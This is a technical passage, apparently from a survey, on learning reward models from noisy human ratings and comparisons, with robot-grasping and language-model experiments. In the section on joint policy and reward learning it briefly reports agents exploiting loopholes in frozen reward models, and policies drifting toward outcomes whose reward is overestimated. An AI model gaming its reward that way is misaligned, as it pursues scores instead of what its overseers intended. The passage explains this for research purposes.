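Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *CleanRM* to binary ratings, such as a user's "like" or "dislike" of a chatbot's answer. They assume that each answer has a true label, good or bad, which the observed rating sometimes flips. Each answer has two flip rates: u, the chance that it gets a bad rating if it is truly good, and v, the chance that it gets a good rating if it is truly bad.

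If good is 1 and bad is 0, a mistaken rating is always too low for a good answer and too high for a bad one. The errors on any one answer therefore can't average to zero unless they never happen. When u and v differ, or vary across answers, the errors can favour some kinds of answer over others.

The ratings alone can't reveal u and v. If g is the share of answers of some kind that are truly good, then

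share rated good = (1 − u)g + v(1 − g)

Suppose users like 60 per cent of these answers. It could be that 60 per cent are good and users make no errors, that 75 per cent are good but users dislike a fifth of the good ones, or that half are good but users also like a fifth of the bad ones. All three fit the ratings, because there is one equation for three unknowns (the share of good answers and the two error rates).

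CleanRM therefore needs a small set of answers whose labels are known to be right. A separate network predicts u and v for each answer with a noisy rating r, and the method uses them to estimate the true label as (r − v)/(1 − u − v). It adjusts the network until the answers with their estimated labels match the clean set as closely as possible. It measures the match with optimal transport, which finds the pairing of the two sets with the smallest total difference in labels and contents. In effect, an answer gets its label from clean examples that resemble it, so the clean set has to cover the kinds of answer on which raters make mistakes.

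### The corrected loss

Once the flip rates are known, CleanRM changes the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if the true label is good, and ℓ₀ the loss if it is bad. We want two new losses, L₁ for answers rated good and L₀ for answers rated bad, with

(1 − u)L₁ + uL₀ = ℓ₁

vL₁ + (1 − v)L₀ = ℓ₀

The first line says that a truly good answer should incur the loss ℓ₁ on average, whichever rating it happened to get. The second says the same for a truly bad answer. Solving the two equations gives

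L₁ = [(1 − v)ℓ₁ − uℓ₀] / (1 − u − v)

L₀ = [(1 − u)ℓ₀ − vℓ₁] / (1 − u − v)

Suppose that, for some kind of answer, raters dislike 30 per cent of the good ones and like 10 per cent of the bad ones, so u is 0.3 and v is 0.1. If the reward model predicts 0.8 for one of these answers, the squared error is ℓ₁ = 0.04 for a like and ℓ₀ = 0.64 for a dislike. The corrected losses are L₁ = (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64)/0.6 = −0.26 and L₀ = (0.7 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04)/0.6 = 0.74.

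| True label | Average loss, uncorrected | Average loss, corrected | Loss with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bad | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The correction raises the best prediction for a kind of answer that is always good from 0.7, the share of good ratings that kind of answer gets, to 1.

The negative loss compensates for the occasions when the same answer gets a bad rating and a loss of 0.74. The correction is right on average but noisier for any single rating, and the noise grows as u + v approaches 1, where the ratings carry no information. With both rates at 0.45, L₁ is 5.5ℓ₁ − 4.5ℓ₀, so each rating has a very large effect in one direction or the other. Pan and colleagues' proof that the loss is unbiased also requires the true flip rates. If the network estimates them incorrectly, the reward model has a new bias.

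### How well the correction works

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets of rated answers. They turned each dataset's scores into good or bad labels, kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table shows how much of the variation in the clean test labels each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average every time.

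| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| TrainRef, the best of the other methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Allowing for uneven noise mattered a good deal. With the same flip rate for every answer, the method lost nearly half of its gain on HelpSteer and more than half on the other two datasets. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, although several other methods had lower absolute errors.

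The researchers then trained two language models against some of these reward models and had another model judge whether the language models' replies to harmful requests were safe. On 2,000 adversarial prompts, the share of safe replies from Qwen3-8B was 66.5 per cent with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9 per cent with TrainRef and 79.4 per cent with CleanRM. The ranking was the same for the second language model and on two other sets of prompts.

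These results are good, but the researchers simulated the noise. They set the flip rates using the predictions of a reward model trained on the clean labels, so the errors followed patterns that a similar network could learn. Real annotators may err for reasons that don't show up in the text, such as tiredness. The "clean" labels were just the datasets' original ratings, which in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. CleanRM recovered those ratings, along with any bias that GPT-4 has.

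### Who decides which labels are clean?

Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from an expert audit or from repeated annotation. Repeated annotation reduces random errors. If each annotator independently has a 30 per cent chance of misjudging an answer, a majority vote among nine will be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. But if most annotators share a bias about that answer, a majority vote makes the wrong label more likely. Of the two methods, only an audit can correct a shared bias, provided the auditor doesn't have the same bias.

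The idea of a clean label is easiest to defend when the task has a checkable requirement. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a user wants to reschedule something for 10 a.m. and one answer changes the time to 2 p.m., so an annotator who prefers that answer has made a mistake.

In Pan and colleagues' other, harder example, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. They say neither quality is better in general, but they suppose the true preference favours practical help and count votes for the empathetic answer as noise. An annotator who cares more about emotional support hasn't misread anything, though, so the label is clean only if we have decided that practical help matters more.

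Before correcting errors in the ratings, a developer has to decide whether to estimate an average over everyone, the preferences of a particular group, each person's own preferences or some compromise that works across groups. Liu and colleagues describe this decision as the central statistical problem with feedback from people who differ. The choice determines which ratings count as errors.

A developer may have good reasons to impose one standard. For example, a company can decide that its chatbot must refuse certain requests no matter how many users want an answer, and a few labels from its own staff are a reasonable way to specify that policy. The correction then applies the policy to the ratings, and calling it noise removal would hide the fact that the company chose the standard.

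One practical check is to show the annotators their supposed mistakes. The one who missed the change to 2 p.m. will probably accept the correction, while the one who preferred the empathetic answer probably won't. If the second annotator had done the audit, CleanRM would have learned the opposite flip rates from the same ratings.

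## Can the noise be modelled when the expert only compares?

Most annotators of language-model answers only say which of two answers is better. The noise model still applies if we assume that the expert privately rates both options, each with its own error, and picks the one with the higher rating.

For two grasps, A and B, the expert then prefers A whenever

R(A) + η_A > R(B) + η_B

or, rearranged, whenever η_B − η_A is less than R(A) − R(B). If the errors are independent and Gaussian with variance σ_n², their difference is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 2σ_n². Therefore

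P(expert prefers A) = Φ( (R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ_n) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. If the latent rewards are 60 and 40 and σ_n is 20, the expert prefers A 76 per cent of the time. A gap of 5 points would lower this to 57 per cent, and a gap of 60 would raise it to 98. This is Thurstone's model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wrote about paired comparisons in 1927. If the two options have different noise variances, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ_n².

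Most reward models for language models use the Bradley–Terry model instead, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Here the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, so

P(expert prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)) / s))

where s sets the size of the errors. Developers normally fix it at 1.

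The two models are hard to tell apart for ordinary choices. If we choose s so that the errors have a standard deviation of 20, the 76 per cent above becomes 78 under Bradley–Terry. The models differ more when the gap is large. With a gap of 100 points, the expert would pick the worse grasp about once in 600 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 4,900 under Thurstone. An accidental click therefore distorts a Bradley–Terry fit less.

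### Comparisons have no units

Suppose we multiply every reward and every noise level by the same positive constant c. The quantity inside Φ becomes

(cR(A) − cR(B)) / √(c²σ_A² + c²σ_B²) = (R(A) − R(B)) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

because c cancels, so every choice probability stays the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* states this result and adds that shifting all the rewards by a constant changes nothing either. Rewards of 60 and 40 with a σ_n of 20 predict exactly the same choices as rewards of 6 and 4 with a σ_n of 2, and collecting more comparisons can't settle which is right.

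When an expert gives the same grasp a numeric rating of 80 and later 40, we can see how large the errors are in points. Asking the expert to compare a grasp with itself doesn't help, because the choice is random whatever σ_n is. Repeating a comparison between two different grasps is more useful, but if A wins 76 per cent of the time, we learn only that the gap between them equals one σ_n, not how many points that is.

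Comparisons can in principle show which options are noisier. If the expert's opinion varies more for grasp C than for the other grasps, C's win rates against them will be closer to 50 per cent. Comparing every pair among five grasps gives ten win rates, and once we fix the reward and noise level of one grasp, only eight unknowns remain. But estimating ten win rates accurately takes hundreds of comparisons, and language-model datasets usually have only a few votes on each pair.

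As with PEBS's corrections for individual raters, the scale makes no difference to how answers rank, but it matters in reinforcement learning.

### Gaussian processes fitted to comparisons

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) combines Thurstone's model of choices with a Gaussian process prior over the latent rewards. Its kernel fixes the signal variance at 1, so the estimated noise level is relative to the spread of the rewards. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) also sets the reward of one arbitrary behaviour to zero. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged, and this constraint removes that ambiguity without ruling out any set of preferences.

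With numeric ratings, the prior and the errors were both Gaussian, so the posterior was too. A choice instead multiplies the prior by the S-shaped function Φ, which makes the posterior non-Gaussian. In the prior from the earlier examples, each reward has a standard deviation of 100 and the rewards of A and B have a correlation of 0.6, so A's reward minus B's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 89. If the expert prefers A and σ_n is 20, large negative differences become very unlikely, but the positive half of the bell curve hardly changes shape. The resulting posterior is lopsided, with a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 58.

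These figures are exact because there is only one comparison. With many overlapping comparisons, the exact integrals quickly become impractical, so software approximates the posterior with a Gaussian. Both groups used the Laplace approximation, which finds the posterior's peak and fits a bell curve with the same curvature there. The peak of a lopsided curve isn't at its mean, so in this example the approximation gives a difference of only 41. Expectation propagation is slower, but it matches means and variances and would return the correct 68 and 58.

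| What the expert says | Estimated difference between A and B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 89 |
| "A is better", exact | 68 | 58 |
| "A is better", Laplace approximation | 41 | 49 |
| "A is 40 points better" | 36 | 27 |

The last row assumes one error for each grasp, as the other rows do, but the earlier example of a rated difference had a single error and gave 38. Rating the difference reduces the uncertainty about it much more than simply choosing the better grasp does. Similarly, *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) found in an experimental comparison that a model learned faster when people said how strongly they preferred an option, apparently even when their answers were inconsistent.

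Chu and Ghahramani tested their method on five standard datasets, training on 100 to 1,000 pairs and predicting 20,000 others. The method got 12 to 18 per cent of them wrong, and did significantly better than a support vector machine on three of the datasets. But they worked out the preferences from exact numerical values in the data, so these tests show little about how well the method works when people are inconsistent.

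Bıyık and colleagues tested theirs with ten people. A robot arm hit a golf ball toward eight targets, and each participant privately gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were and learned the reward as a function of its shot's speed and angle, using 15 comparisons for each method. The table shows how well each method predicted five further choices per person, and how participants rated its best shot from 1 to 9.

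| Reward model | Correct predictions | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The linear model was at a disadvantage because its reward always peaks at an extreme of speed or angle, so it can never favour a target in the middle. The experiment therefore supports using a flexible reward function and choosing questions carefully, but it doesn't test whether the noise model is right. In the simulations, the researchers generated the answers from the same noise model they fitted.

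The flexibility is a disadvantage when there are more features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) adds a simulated swimming robot with ten features. When the robot's true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still did worse than the linear model after 200 comparisons. The paper also notes that the same model can use numeric evaluations where available, and even a few would supply the missing units.

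All these methods assume that the expert has one reward in mind and responds to every difference in it, however small. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents a framework that also covers people who can't tell similar options apart and people with several conflicting goals.

### What a majority vote discards

When several annotators compare the same two answers, many developers keep only the majority's choice. A vote of 3 to 2 then produces the same label as a vote of 5 to 0, although the gap between the answers is probably much larger in the second case. Under Thurstone's model, the gap is about 0.36σ_n if 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer and about 1.2σ_n if 80 per cent do. The majority can also be wrong by chance. If 60 per cent of all annotators prefer answer A, a panel of five will favour B about 32 per cent of the time,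 and the label will not show how divided the panel was.

Developers can avoid this loss by training on the share of votes, known as a soft label. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals that share, so a close vote leads to similar rewards. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows, which encourages overconfidence.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compared the two kinds of label. In one test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, a dataset with several votes per pair, and evaluated it on two benchmarks of answer pairs, RewardBench and PPE-P. They measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes and would be 0.693 for a model that gave each answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

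| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench cross-entropy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 72.6% | 0.584 | 60.4% | 0.663 |
| Majority choice | 69.0% | 0.899 | 59.9% | 0.911 |

The model trained on majority labels picked the better answer more often than not, but on both benchmarks its probabilities were worse than if it had given each answer a 50 per cent chance. With a 3-billion-parameter model and the same data, however, majority labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7 to 75.9 per cent, and in a few other tests they improved cross-entropy slightly.

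Soft labels still don't show why a vote was split. An answer might be 20 points better on average but divisive, with a σ_n of 20 for each option, or only 5 points better with a σ_n of 5. Both cases produce a 76 per cent share. Bradley–Terry has a fixed noise level, so it must assign the same reward gap in both cases.

### Adding two thresholds

To separate these cases, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds two yes-or-no labels to each answer. One says whether its quality is above a low threshold t₁, and the other whether it is above a higher threshold t₂. The model assumes that annotators apply the thresholds to the same noisy private rating that determines their choices. For an answer with latent reward R and noise level σ_n, the shares of "yes" labels are then

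q₁ = Φ((R − t₁)/σ_n) and q₂ = Φ((R − t₂)/σ_n)

If z₁ and z₂ are the values for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂, these become R − t₁ = σ_n z₁ and R − t₂ = σ_n z₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

σ_n = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and R = t₁ + σ_n z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 30 and 70, and annotators place an answer above the low one 93.3 per cent of the time and above the high one 30.9 per cent of the time. Then z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so σ_n is 40/2 = 20 and R is 30 + 20 × 1.5 = 60. If the answer were more divisive, with the same reward but a σ_n of 40, annotators would place it above the two thresholds 77 and 40 per cent of the time. One threshold wouldn't be enough to determine both R and σ_n, because a reward of 45 with a σ_n of 10 and a reward of 90 with a σ_n of 40 would both give the same 93.3 per cent for the low threshold.

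Comparisons have no units, so the thresholds supply them. If we had assigned the same thresholds the values 3 and 7, we would have got a reward of 6 and a σ_n of 2. Thresholds that are very close together give nearly the same information, and with extreme thresholds almost every answer gets the same label.

Two such labels amount to a rating of low, medium or high, so the method works by reintroducing coarse ratings. *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) already used this kind of threshold model to link a latent function to ordered categories.

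In practice each answer gets only one pair of labels, so a neural network has to estimate the shares by pooling similar answers. The researchers first tried this on simulated data with known rewards and noise levels. The network recovered both when trained with the threshold labels, while a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone did not. The advantage shrank as they corrupted more of the threshold labels, but remained when 40 per cent were wrong.

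They had no human threshold labels for real answers, so they made substitutes. Either an existing reward model (Skywork) or a language model acting as a judge scored every answer, and the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for some of the resulting reward models, with the best figure for each dataset and model size in bold. All except the majority version learned from soft labels.

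| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Gaussian, comparisons only | Gaussian with Skywork thresholds | Gaussian with DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | **82.1%** | 80.4% |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% | **83.8%** |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | **83.1%** |
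| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | **88.2%** | 88.0% | 87.6% |

The gains are large on MultiPref and absent in the last row. Labels from a stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did raise the figure in that row to 88.8 per cent. Half of the threshold labels gave most of the benefit. The researchers also trained a small language model with PPO against reward models built from MultiPref. Its answers, as scored by a larger reward model, stayed good with the threshold versions but soon got worse with majority labels or the comparison-only Gaussian model.

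It is less clear that the improvement came from a better noise estimate. Skywork scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench, so its labels add a good deal of knowledge about which answers are better, and none of the competing models received them. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same extra labels would have been a fairer comparison. The gains don't come only from copying the labeller, though, since three of the four models in the table trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels beat the 81.7 per cent it scores alone.

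The substitute labels also break the proof's assumption that the thresholds and the choices reflect the same noisy opinions. The language-model judges ran with randomness turned off, so their scores contain little of the disagreement between people that the variance is supposed to represent. Annotators could supply proper labels by marking each answer as poor, acceptable or good while making their comparisons.

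### Annotators with different reliability

So far the noise has depended on the answer. It may also depend on who is judging. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, extend Bradley–Terry with a reliability a(x) for an annotator with characteristics x, such as age and familiarity with chatbots:

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(x)(R(A) − R(B))))

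Multiplying the reward gap by the reliability a(x) has the same effect as dividing the noise by a(x). If the gap is 1, an annotator with reliability 2 picks the better answer 88 per cent of the time, and one with reliability 0.5 picks it 62 per cent of the time. An annotator with zero reliability chooses at random, and one with negative reliability tends to pick the worse answer.

The scale problem returns here, since doubling every reliability and halving every reward changes no probability. Reversing the sign of both also changes nothing, so the choices alone can't distinguish reliable annotators from annotators who tend to pick the worse option under the opposite rewards. Liu and colleagues remove both ambiguities by fixing the weight of one annotator characteristic at 1. They then alternate between improving the rewards with the reliabilities held constant and the reverse, because the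 loss is convex in each separately but not in both together.

The method was applied to PRISM by turning its numerical scores into 42,306 comparisons, with the higher-scored answer marked as preferred. The conversion discards the size of each difference, so a pair scored 55 and 54 counts the same as a pair scored 90 and 10.

Estimated reliability was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models than for the baseline familiarity group. Fluent English added only 0.009. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are very narrow (0.277 to 0.289 for the age effect), probably too narrow, because the formula treats all the comparisons as independent. Each of the 1,500 annotators contributed about 28 comparisons on average, and many of these reuse the same scores.

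The model also assumes one reward function for all annotators, so it can't separate carelessness from a difference in taste. If younger annotators consistently preferred shorter answers than the others did, their choices would fit the shared reward function badly and their estimated reliability would fall. Repeating some comparisons would help separate the two, because careless annotators would change their answers more often than annotators with unusual but stable tastes.

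## How do the reward model and the policy learn together, and did it work on robots?

A robot that has just started learning to grasp drops most objects. If the expert rates only these early attempts, the reward model learns to distinguish very bad grasps from bad ones but has no data on the firm, level grasps the policy should eventually produce. A Gaussian process with a zero mean predicts a reward close to zero for grasps far from any that were rated. Zero is much higher than the rating of a dropped box on an expert's scale from −1000 to 1000, so the policy would move toward unfamiliar grasps whether or not they were good.

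Rating more of the early attempts doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the true reward rises with grip force up to some point and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If it is trained only on ratings of weak grips, it will predict that a firmer grip is always better, and more such ratings would only make its estimate of the slope more precise. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this argument for language models. A model that can't represent the true reward exactly learns the best approximation for the answers it was trained on, which is generally not the best one for the answers the policy gives after it changes. Agents can also exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes experiments in which agents found loopholes in frozen reward models, which weren't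 updated with new feedback to close them.

Daniel and colleagues therefore train the policy and the reward model together. As the policy improves, it produces better grasps for the expert to rate, and those ratings make the reward model more accurate for the kinds of grasps the policy is learning to make. Some language model developers now do much the same. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls repeated updating a common remedy for reward models that become unreliable as the policy changes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that in this iterative form of RLHF, the current policy generates the reward model's training data. Faults in either one can therefore spread to the other.

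### One round of learning

The robot starts with a random policy and a reward model that has no ratings. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The software draws several sets of control parameters from the policy. These are the numbers that determine a movement, such as the angles of the hand's joints. The robot tries each set.
2. The software reduces each attempt to its outcome o, for example the force at each fingertip.
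3. The reward model predicts a reward for each outcome. If it is very uncertain about a promising one, the robot repeats that attempt in front of the expert, who rates it, and the software refits the model.
4. The policy learner receives the posterior mean μ(o) for every attempt and takes a limited step toward higher predicted rewards.

Daniel and colleagues describe the steps in this order, but their pseudocode updates the policy before asking for ratings. That would waste the first round, because without ratings the reward model predicts zero for every attempt, so the update has no basis for favoring one over another.

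Even when the expert has rated an attempt, the policy learner uses the reward model's posterior mean instead of that rating, so shrinkage reduces the effect of an accidental overrating.

Repeating an attempt for the expert to rate can introduce another error. The box may sit slightly differently the second time, but the pseudocode stores the new rating with the outcome of the original attempt. The reward model would then treat any difference between the two grasps as observation noise.

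### How far the policy moves in one round

Daniel and colleagues update the policy with relative entropy policy search (REPS). Peters, Mulling and Altun introduced REPS in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010) because policy updates often lose information from earlier attempts, which can make learning settle too early on a poor solution. REPS limits how much the new distribution of behaviour can differ from the old one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* (2017) explains that some related methods limit only an approximation of this divergence.

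The developer chooses the limit, ε. Daniel (2016), in *Learning Hierarchical Policies from Human Ratings*, derives the update that gives the highest expected reward within it. In the reward-learning version, each attempt gets a weight

weight ∝ exp((μ(o) − V) / η)

V is the expected reward from the attempt's starting situation, so an easy start doesn't increase an attempt's weight. If every attempt starts the same way, V cancels out. The temperature, η, determines how strongly the weights favour the best attempts, and the algorithm calculates it from ε. The algorithm then fits a new policy to the weighted attempts. If the policy is a Gaussian, its new mean and variance are the weighted mean and variance of the control parameters.

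Suppose the only control parameter is the angle of the thumb. The robot tries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees, and the model predicts rewards of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. The five angles have a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 14.

| Temperature η | Weight on the best attempt | New mean angle | New standard deviation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 34° | 13.8° | 0.04 |
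| 40 | 43% | 39° | 12.2° | 0.22 |
| 20 | 64% | 45° | 8.7° | 0.61 |

If ε is very small, the policy hardly changes and the robot needs many more attempts. If ε is large, the policy moves straight to the best attempt so far and loses most of the variation needed to find a better one, perhaps at 60 degrees.

Multiplying all the predicted rewards by ten would also multiply η by ten and leave the weights unchanged, so the scale of the expert's ratings doesn't affect the policy update.

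Small steps also suit the reward model, because its predictions are reliable only near outcomes the expert has rated. REPS limits how much the distribution of control parameters changes at each update. This also limits how much the distribution of outcomes changes, as long as the robot and the task stay the same, because passing two distributions through the same process can't make them more different. REPS measures the change from the previous policy rather than from a fixed starting point, as the penalty in standard RLHF does, so the policy can still end up far from where it began after many updates.

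### Why the reward depends on outcomes

The reward model predicts rewards from outcome features rather than control parameters, partly because there are usually far fewer features. The simulated arm has 100 control parameters and five outcome features. The robot hand has 15 joints and five fingertips. By the worst-case rate given earlier, with a smoothness of 3, reducing the squared error to a tenth takes about 68 times as many ratings with five inputs, 3,200 times as many with 15, and 5 × 10^17 times as many with 100. A model based on joint angles would also have to learn how the hand's position produces forces, while the robot can measure those forces directly.

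Pinsler (2017), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Robotic Grasps From Human Preferences*, tested this choice on a simulated robot that chooses between two policies for throwing a ball at a goal. The feedback consisted of comparisons. One version first learned a reward from two outcome features, the ball's distance from the goal and its launch speed. It chose the better policy more than 80 per cent of the time after 150 throws and almost always after 400. A version that learned directly from the control parameters improved much more slowly.

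The disadvantage of a model of outcomes is that it doesn't identify the actions that lead to them. It may predict a high reward for a certain pattern of forces, but it has no information about which joint angles produce that pattern. The policy has to find those angles by trial and error, so the robot makes many more attempts than the expert rates.

### The simulated arm

Daniel and colleagues mostly tested on the simulated arm, usually with ten runs of each setting and with the noisy program described earlier in place of a human expert. Twenty numbers described the movement of each of the arm's five joints, making up the 100 control parameters. Among the standard rules for choosing questions, the one that asked for the fewest ratings needed fewer than about 50 over 800 attempts, whereas ordinary REPS used a score for every attempt.

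"Learning a Reward Model from Noisy Expert Ratings" also compares its method with Bayesian optimisation, which here fits a Gaussian process to predict reward from the control parameters and repeatedly tries the most promising ones. After 50 ratings, Bayesian optimisation had not found a good solution, and the paper's method was significantly better. But Bayesian optimisation needs a rating for every attempt, so it had made only 50 attempts, while the other method had also learned from many unrated ones. The comparison is fair if the expert's time is the main constraint, but it doesn't show which method would need less time on the robot.

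"Learning a Reward Model from Noisy Expert Ratings" also compares its method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The arm had to pass through one or two given points, and each task had 20 control parameters. The demonstrations were imperfect but came within 0.1 units of the points. The table shows the average reward of the best policy, out of a perfect 1,000. An interaction is one rating or one demonstration.

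| Task and method | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point, ratings | 995 | 999 | 999 |
| One point, demonstrations | 983 | 977 | 984 |
| Two points, ratings | 971 | 998 | 999 |
| Two points, demonstrations | 994 | 996 | 996 |

Demonstrations did better only on the harder task with just five interactions, probably because a demonstration describes a whole movement, while a rating is a single number. The results for one point are a little suspicious because, if the reward followed the same formula as in the reaching task, the demonstrations would have scored at least 990, more than the policies trained on them. Better-tuned inverse reinforcement learning might have closed the gap.

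None of these comparisons removes the noise model while keeping everything else the same. The simulated arm would have been a convenient place for this test because the researchers controlled the true noise. They could have run the same loop with σ_n fixed near zero, or with an ordinary curve fit in place of the Gaussian process. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the success came from modelling the expert's error and how much from the useful features, the cautious policy updates or the choice of questions.

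### Grasping a box without seeing it

The robot test used a five-fingered hand on a seven-joint arm. The robot had no camera and no information about the object or where the fingers touched it. It calculated the force at each fingertip from the torques in its joints. The object was a cardboard box that measured 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres and held 350 grams of metal, so the robot could not lift it with a very weak grip or by crushing the cardboard.

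Each trial had ten rounds of 15 grasps, so the expert's 6, 12 and 27 ratings covered between 4 and 18 per cent of the grasps in a trial. After the experiments, the researchers labelled the grasps to measure progress. A grasp scored −1 if the box stayed on the table or slipped when nudged, 0 if the robot held the box firmly but at the wrong angle, and 1 if it held the box firmly in its original orientation. By this measure, the robot succeeded in all three trials.

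The third trial needed the most ratings because the hand broke. Performance had risen quickly, but after about 80 grasps the outermost joint of the thumb failed and the learned grasp stopped working. The same control parameters now produced different forces, so outcomes changed suddenly even though the policy changed in small steps. These forces were far from any the expert had rated, so the reward model's uncertainty rose and the robot requested more ratings. It then learned a different grasp. This was a single, unplanned event, but a frozen reward model could not have adapted in this way.

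With the hand-coded reward for total fingertip force, the robot was lifting the box reliably by the end of two of the trials, and it succeeded in 10 of the last 15 grasps of the third, but it always lifted the box at the wrong angle. A balanced grip and one that presses mainly on one side can have the same total force. The learned model had no orientation feature either, but the expert could see the box tilt and rate the grasp accordingly, so the model could learn which patterns of force tended to go with a level box.

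Three successes in three trials are encouraging, but a method that worked only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of doing as well. The researchers also served as the experts in all the real-robot tests. They knew how the algorithm worked and which features it used, so they may well have rated more consistently than an outsider would. Their 2015 paper leaves tests with non-experts for future work.

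### From a box to a pestle

The researchers then gave the robot a wooden pestle, 18 centimetres long and thicker at one end. They started a new trial with only the six ratings from the first box trial, and the robot could not ask for more. The robot learned to hold the pestle reliably, using different joint angles to produce similar fingertip forces.

This test is hard because the robot had to train a new policy on an old reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for a completely new one. The transfer probably worked because the two objects were similar in size and needed similar forces. The old ratings would be a poor guide to picking up an egg, which needs a different force. The researchers ran the pestle test only once.

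### Later attempts

*Segmented active reward learning* (Olsthoorn, 2017) rebuilt the method at another university with a different policy learner. A simulated two-joint arm had to pass through a point at a set time and, in a harder task, also follow a flat plane near the end. A program acted as the expert and gave noisy ratings. The table compares average results over repeated runs with results from a programmed reward that measured the error directly.

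| Task and reward | Distance from the point | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Point, learned reward | 1.5 cm | 20.5 |
| Point, programmed reward | 0.075 cm | None |
| Point and plane, learned reward | 4.2 cm | 45 |
| Point and plane, programmed reward | 1.7 cm | None |

About 20 ratings were again enough to learn a simple task, though a formula was far more precise when one was available. In the harder task, the reward model tended to overestimate the policy's reward and needed large corrections during learning. This is a risk of learning the two together, because training a policy to get high predicted rewards can also push it toward outcomes whose rewards the model overestimates. Learning was more stable when the expert rated segments of each movement separately and each segment had its own Gaussian process. The average distance from the point fell to 2.0 cm with 52 ratings.

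Olsthoorn also acted as the human expert. In the simple task, one run came within 0.9 cm of the point after 25 ratings. Olsthoorn says the reported runs of the harder task went exceptionally well and that others did not.

The thesis also shows how the choice of features limits what an expert can teach. The features were the arm's average positions during four segments of the movement, and the arm learned to approach the point from above. An approach from below would have been more elegant, but the expert could not teach it because the averages contained too little information about the path.

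Pinsler, working in the same laboratory as Daniel and colleagues, replaced the ratings with comparisons, partly because people's rating standards drift. He wanted the system to learn several types of grasp for different objects. In simulation, the success rate on a few known objects rose from 58 to 89 per cent over 250 attempts. With a larger set of objects, it began at about 50 per cent, fell to 25 per cent after 50 attempts and recovered only to 53 per cent after 500. Pinsler suggests improving either the reward model or the way the system chooses where to grip, so the feedback may not have been the main problem. He did not try the method on a real robot.

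## When is another rating worth asking for?

After each round of learning, the software either asks the expert to rate an attempt or continues without asking. Daniel and colleagues make this decision in two steps. They first use a formula called an acquisition function to pick the attempt that seems most worth rating. They then ask for a rating only if the attempt's reward is uncertain enough to justify it.

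The software can request ratings only for attempts the robot has already made, because the reward model contains no information about how to produce a new outcome.

### Uncertainty relative to noise

The second test is

σ(o) / σ_n > λ

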